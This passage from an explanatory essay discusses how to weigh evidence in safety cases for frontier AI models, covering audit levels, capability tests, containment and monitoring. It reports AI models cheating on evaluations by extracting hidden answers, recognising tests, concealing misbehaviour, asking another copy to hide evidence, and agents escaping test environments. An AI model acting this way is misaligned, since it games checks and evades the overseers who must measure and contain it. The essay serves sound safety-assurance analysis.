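| AAL-2 | Months; some access to model internals, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, records and staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
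| AAL-4 | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on the computing hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at AAL-1 largely rely on what the company tells them, so they would probably miss the selective reporting in the shuttle example. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and look for cherry-picked results. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditors.

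Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They list what they expect each level to detect, but report early pilots only for AAL-1. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. A regulator could test the levels by planting known faults and counting how many the auditors find.

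The amount of access a company gives can itself be evidence. Kim and colleagues give the lowest rating when they can't see enough, so that rating records a lack of information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification. That seems fair if a company with a good result would probably have shown it. But a company may also refuse because of a contract or a privacy law, so Brundage and colleagues want a fair process for settling disputes.

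### A register entry

The entry below is an invented example about the two clean campaigns. The developer and the assessor each fill in a column, so a reader can see that they agree about the test results and disagree about the recordings.

| | Developer | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on the route in daylight | Agrees |
| Evidence | No misses in two campaigns of 1,000 recordings, with detector version 2.3 | Agrees; has checked the logs |
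| Producer | Our own test team; we ran no other campaigns | Agrees; the computer's usage records match |
| Source of recordings | Two batches, filmed in different towns | One firm edited and sold both |
| Chance of no hard cases | 20% for each batch, separately | 20% for both together |
| Ratio for 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Grade | Moderate | Low |
| Other evidence | The image test found 6 misses in 10,000; at that rate, 2,000 clean tests would happen 30% of the time | Agrees that the results are compatible |
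| Open defeaters | None | The seller may have removed crowded or blurred footage |
| Enough for version A? | Nearly: 995 more clean tests would make 2,995, the number for 95% confidence | No: more recordings from this seller would leave the defeater open |
| What would change your mind? | Proof that the seller edited both batches by the same rule | Unedited footage showing that the seller removed nothing difficult |
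| Expires if | The detector, camera or route changes | Agrees |
| Next step | Ask the seller for three days of unedited footage from each town | Agrees; will choose the days and compare the footage with the recordings |

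## Applying the method to frontier models

The shuttle's detector has one job, and a town can write down how well it must do that job. But people use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, for many jobs, such as writing software, answering medical questions and running long tasks on other computers. A developer who argues that such a model won't contribute to a catastrophe usually makes at least one of three claims: the model can't do the harmful thing, its safeguards would stop it, or it isn't disposed to do it.

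A log showing that a filter blocked 1,000 requests for help with a weapon is evidence that the safeguards work, but not that the model was unable to help.

### An early comparison of the three claims

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the three claims with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or wouldn't steal (trustworthiness). The paper adds a fourth argument, deference, in which people accept an AI adviser's word that another system is safe. Deference works only if the adviser is trustworthy, so it needs the same kind of evidence as a claim about disposition.

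Each argument is rated on how soon developers could use it, the most confidence it could give, and how capable a model it could cover. An argument rated "strong" for confidence could make the risk acceptable by itself, while one rated "moderate" would need support from other arguments.

| Claim | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it (tests of dangerous capabilities) | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
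| Safeguards stop it | Moderate to strong | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| It isn't disposed to do it (the model isn't faking good behaviour) | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings are four researchers' judgements of the best version of each argument, so the "strong" rating does not apply to a careless capability test. Inability arguments become harder to make as models grow more capable, because a model that could do half of all paid mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Clymer and colleagues therefore expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and later on trustworthiness.

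In March 2024 they thought existing systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capabilities. A developer with such evidence can no longer base its safety case about cyberattacks on the model's inability to carry them out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring, which all fall under the other two claims.

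### Showing that a model can't

Clymer and colleagues set out the inability argument as a series of steps. A red team lists ways in which people, or the model itself, could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that anyone able to cause the harm should be able to complete. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training) on worked examples. The developer also has to argue that the model won't gain the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the attackers it stands in for.

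Several classes of evidence bear on this chain: tests of whether the model fails, trials of whether it helps people, and expert judgement about how the proxy tasks relate to the real harm. Failures on much easier versions of the task should get the most weight, provided the testers tried hard to bring the ability out. Clymer and colleagues call the gap between what the model can do and what the dangerous task requires a margin of safety. New prompts and tools often improve a model's performance after release, so a model that only just fails today gives little reassurance.

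Clymer and colleagues regard fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best way to reveal a hidden ability. Reinforcement learning is a weaker check, because it rewards successes but does little to make the model search for them cleverly. Even demonstrations can miss an ability if there are too few of them, or if the model would succeed by a method the demonstrators didn't use.

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

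METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

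| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on the claim being tested. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work of a given length should count cheating as failure. If the claim is that the model can't do something, that rule is dangerous because it can understate the model's ability. A run that ended in cheating doesn't show that the model would have failed by honest means, and an attacker wouldn't care about the rules. But counting every such run as a success could overstate the ability, because finding a bug in a test is easier than doing some of its tasks.

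Discarding the runs removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is nearly 900 times the lower end. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, so a figure of 71 or 270 hours is also an extrapolation well beyond the length of the tasks.

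METR treats none of the three figures as a robust measurement, and an assessor should grade them "very low" as evidence for a claim of inability. METR still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, relying on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but a trend shows what to expect of a typical new model and can't rule out that this one is unusual. By contrast, METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max put the time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That measurement could support part of the argument, because even the top of the interval was under six hours.

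The June evaluation was also only partly independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's staff had to approve the published post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### A coding benchmark with broken tests

A model can fail a test because the test is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI selected the 138 that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

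- In 49, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution could do without. One required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected problems that a model didn't reliably solve, and broken problems are common among those. The 82 broken problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all 82 would score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A rise or plateau near that ceiling is therefore weak evidence of a model's skill.

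OpenAI also found a fault that raises scores. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that the models' training data included them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

An assessor can't assume that the two faults cancel out. Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, which is a problem when a developer is selling a coding tool but errs on the side of caution when the developer is arguing that the model can't do something. Flawed tests make a model look less capable than it is, which would favour a developer who used the score to show that the model couldn't write dangerous software. The assessor therefore needs to downgrade the same benchmark differently for each claim.

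OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its endorsement after finding that roughly 30% of the tests were flawed, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. If the same share of the public tasks is flawed, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed flawed tests in at least 10% of all tasks. It might have done so by guessing the unstated requirements. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already found another explanation for some models, which had copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

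### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks test a model alone, but many worries about misuse are about what a person could do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of such help. The researchers assigned 76 people to work with the internet and 77 to work with language models. Most participants were undergraduates, and 84% had little experience of biology.

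Random assignment is a good reason to start this item at "high" for the claim that models like these give little help to novices like these. Only 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The main analysis kept the other 25 and counted them as not having completed the work, which preserves the benefit of random assignment. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, which would tend to hide a difference between the groups, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

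The trial's size limits what it could show. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet alone. If access to a model doubled that to 20%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time. If access tripled it to 30%, the trial would find one about 88% of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be only about 1.6 times (0.95 ÷ 0.59) as likely if the model had no effect as if it doubled the success rate, and about 8 times as likely as if it tripled the rate. Such a trial can support a claim that a model doesn't help novices enormously, but it provides little support for a claim that the model doesn't help them at all.

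The item loses further steps when a developer applies it to a newer model or to more skilled people. The models in the trial date from mid-2025. A developer who cites the trial for a late-2026 model needs a separate argument that the newer model is no more helpful, which would be hard to make on current trends.

### Showing that the safeguards hold

In an argument from control, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and claims that restrictions prevent that harm. The restrictions include isolation from outside networks, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of the model's actions. Some of these are conventional software, so the developer can inspect a network barrier, or even prove properties of it, in ways that aren't possible for the model. Tests, logs and incident reports provide the rest of the evidence.

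Attacks by a red team that knows the safeguards and assumes the worst about the model should get the most weight. Clymer and colleagues have the red team look for the best strategy available to a hostile user or model, and then show that it fails. The large advantage over arguments about disposition is that the developer doesn't need to know what the model would want to do. The red team also has advantages over a real attacker, because it knows the countermeasures and can try again after each failure.

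The calculation used for the shuttle works badly for frontier models because attackers, unlike pedestrians, search for blind spots and repeat whichever method works. If a red team made 299 attempts to escape from a sandbox and all of them failed, the usual formula would give 95% confidence that at most 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. An attacker who found a method the red team missed could succeed more often than that. The number of attempts therefore matters less than how varied they are and who made them.

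Several findings would lower the rank of an item about safeguards. If someone could steal the model's weights, they could run it without safeguards, so Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition. Red-teaming gives weaker evidence as models improve if a very capable model might think of things the red team can't. Two monitors trained on similar data may overlook the same thing, much as a backup brake would fail with the detector if both used one camera.

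### Incidents as evidence about containment

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing its agents had got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then paused research workloads that could run code or reach the internet, and restored a more limited way to run code. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Citing TechCrunch, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links that pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

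These are field evidence, and their weight depends on how the developer worded the claim. "Our test environments contain the models that run in them" is a universal claim, so a single escape refutes it, no matter how many earlier runs went well. A claim about a rate, such as at most one escape in a million runs, could still be true after one escape. To judge that claim, the assessor would need to know the number of runs, and couldn't count a thousand copies of one model working together as a thousand independent trials.

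Repairs change what an incident is evidence about. Once a developer has rebuilt the environment, an escape from the old one no longer refutes a claim about the current one. It remains process evidence, because the people who overlooked the old weakness may have designed the replacement. A later escape would be strong evidence against the repairs if it came from a rebuilt environment, but if it came from one the developer hadn't yet upgraded, it would be better evidence of how slowly the upgrade was going.

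An incident can also support a claim. If a monitor raised the alarm and staff stopped the run quickly, that is evidence that detection works. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI now aims for an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical boundaries, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These targets don't support any claim until someone records the times achieved in drills or real events.

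A company shouldn't get much credit for having no reported incidents. Its containment may be good, but its monitors may also have missed incidents, or it may not have disclosed them. Assessors can learn more from the absence of reports if the company has committed to disclosing incidents and outsiders can inspect its logs.

### Showing that the model wouldn't

A claim about disposition is the hardest of the three to support because it has to cover situations no one has tested. According to Clymer and colleagues, a well-behaved model might misbehave later because it receives a rare input that was absent from testing, or because real use differs systematically from the tests. For example, a model that tells people what they want to hear may seem honest while human graders can check its answers, but become misleading when they can't.

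Developers can limit the harm from rare, isolated failures by having several systems check one another. They can also expand a model's use in stages while monitoring whether failures become more common. Neither measure helps much if many copies misbehave together without warning.

If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in tests could come from being well disposed or from behaving well only when tested. METR observed substantial test awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raised a similar concern about models deliberately failing capability tests.

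The following figures are invented. A well-disposed model breaks a rule in 1 test in 1,000. A badly disposed model breaks a rule in 1 in 10 of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. The developer runs 100 tests and sees no violations, which would happen about 90% of the time with the well-disposed model.

| Share of tests that the badly disposed model recognises | Its chance of a clean run | Likelihood ratio in favour of good disposition |
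|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00003 | 34,000 |
| Half | 0.006 | 150 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| All | 1 | 0.9 |

If the model recognises a random 90% of tests, running 1,000 of them restores the ratio to about 8,500. But a 20% chance that it recognises every test would cap the ratio at 5, as the same doubt did for the shuttle's recordings. More realistic tests would help, as would logs of ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

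*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. We would see a similar fall whether the model had become less inclined to scheme or better at recognising tests. An assessor should therefore ask how often the model recognised tests before and after training, alongside the scheming rate.

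### Reasoning traces and activations

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can show why a model behaved as it did. In OpenAI's benchmark audit, GPT-5.2 solved a task whose tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention. In its trace, the model recalled the version of the software in which the parameter had appeared, which is evidence of contamination, though the result alone would have looked like skill.

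A trace can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, which would let the developer estimate the recognition rate in the table above. Clymer and colleagues rated readable reasoning among the top three arguments overall. But a trace is good evidence only if it reflects the computation that determines the model's behavior. Training a model to produce innocent-looking traces would teach it to hide its reasons, and METR credits OpenAI with not doing this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that trace monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

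Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, or activations, instead of its words. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues judged that interpretability methods weren't fine-grained enough to justify safety with confidence. Developers have since begun using a simpler version. Help Net Security describes classifiers at OpenAI that inspect the model's activations at every token (a short piece of text) and pass possible concerns to automated investigators. These investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

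A hypothetical example shows why there are two stages. Of 10 million sessions, 100 contain a real attempt to get around a restriction. A classifier catches 99 of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the innocent sessions, about 10,000 in all. Only about 1 in 100 flagged sessions contains a real attempt, so a flag alone is weak evidence of misconduct, and a person or an automated system has to review each one.

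The 99 out of 100 figure matters more for a safety case and is harder to establish. Developers can plant violations and count how many the classifier finds, but planted violations may produce different activations from real ones. An assessor should rate a classifier higher if its tests included kinds of misconduct that were absent from its training.

None of these sources is strong by itself. They are most useful together, because if a model passed its tests by recognising them, its trace or activations might still show it. The combined evidence is weaker if the developer cites a monitor as independent evidence after using its output to train the model.

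### Visible misconduct as a good sign

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported this. METR reasons that a company whose monitoring catches such conduct would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

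The same record counts against the claim that the model isn't disposed to misbehave and in favour of the claim that the monitoring works. It supports the claim about monitoring only moderately, because much of the misconduct was fairly overt, and a monitor that could catch nothing subtle would still have caught it. The incidents also included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, which is a reason to test the monitoring against deliberate evasion.

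METR says that ordinary testing before release can't establish whether models are merely learning to evade the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. The higher AI Assurance Levels would give auditors that sort of access.

### Thresholds as criticality levels

Companies tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, which serve some of the same purposes as criticality levels in aviation. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework specifies when safeguards must be in place, and the weighing above suggests what evidence to ask for.

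| Level | Claim that the developer needs | Evidence that deserves most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Below High | The model can't do the harm | Failures on easier versions of the task, after fine-tuning |
| High | Safeguards prevent the harm after release | Attacks by an informed red team on the version that people will use |
| Critical | Safeguards also hold during training and testing | Attacks on the research environment, and timed drills with planted violations |

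OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An assessor still has to translate that phrase into falsifiable claims, such as "no member of the red team obtained a complete answer in 500 hours of trying".

The same approach can apply to Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological capabilities, CB-1 and the more serious CB-2. A claim that a model falls short of CB-2 should need a wider margin of safety than the same claim about CB-1, because a mistake could do more harm. A trial with novices would provide little evidence about any threshold that concerns what expert teams could achieve.

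Developers place a model above or below a capability threshold largely on the basis of test results, whereas engineers can set the level of an aircraft program before testing it, by asking what would happen if it failed. This difference is troubling because a faulty test can both make a model look safe and reduce the amount of evidence that anyone asks for. Suppose a company set a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is either 11.3 or 71 hours depending on how cheating is scored, so the scoring rule would determine how much scrutiny the model received.

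A model should count as having crossed a threshold unless the evidence gives good reason to think that it hasn't. OpenAI did something like this with Astra. After deciding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to it without waiting for proof.

### Evidence before a training run

A model's release used to be the obvious time to make a safety case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier point, stating that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it would be hard to make them as rigorous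 as those for aviation or nuclear power.

A safety case for training concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. The containment and monitors do exist, so tests of them can be direct evidence, but evidence about the model's disposition has to come from earlier or smaller versions. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to gather more evidence of alignment. That order was sensible, but OpenAI also refers to complexity that emerges at each new level of capability, so a small run may not predict a large one. The developer could strengthen the inference from small runs to large ones by forecasting the results of several intermediate runs and publishing how often the forecasts were right.

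European rules apply more to models in use. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet duties under the EU AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices align with the code and with a Californian law. The framework's processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to some internal uses where a model might get round oversight.

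According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It will also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. These revisions matter more than the scheduled reviews, since a model can change a great deal in six months.

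In the newest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's capabilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. A News reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor the model.

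OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values of the measure are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 120. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has one of 8^(100/120) ≈ 5.7, though neither predicts the passage better. Outsiders also can't verify the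 values OpenAI has published, which come from its own internal code. A threshold that determines how much evidence a company must produce needs a measure that others can repeat.

### The complaint from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but dropped much of the practice. Their main objection is that frontier safety cases are mostly arguments, made at the point of deployment, that tests have found nothing terrible, whereas in older industries a safety case develops with the system from the first design to retirement. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

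They also criticise one published argument for placing test evidence directly beneath a claim, with no reasoning to connect the two. Another criticism concerns the proposal by Clymer and colleagues that outside experts should write a "risk case" against each system, to be read alongside the developer's safety case. They point out that British defence authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases. This objection is weaker than it looks, because by their own account risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and Clymer and colleagues want to use both. An outside team paid to find what the developer missed still seems useful.

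One objection is that the older methods assume a specification, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose model should do. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this. They expect many quantitative methods, especially formal methods, to work poorly for such models. They also call setting safety requirements one of the most significant challenges, because frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive theirs.

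The reply is a good answer to demands for a complete specification or a numerical failure rate, but it doesn't excuse developers from listing hazards, recording what they did about each one and naming the person who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues sketch this process for the hazard of a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The hazard comes partly from the training data, and the developer can't remove all of it. Later training and then further safeguards reduce the risk of harmful answers, and someone has to decide whether to accept what is left. Each step can produce evidence while there is still time to change the model.

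Some of the most important requirements are easy to specify. For example, "no process in this environment can open a connection to an outside network" is a claim about conventional software, and engineers have decades of experience testing such claims. The 2026 incidents concerned boundaries of roughly this kind, so the lack of a specification is a poor excuse, at least for containment. It is a much better excuse for a claim such as "the model isn't disposed to deceive people", because a developer would first have to define what counts as deception in a negotiation, a novel or a surprise party.
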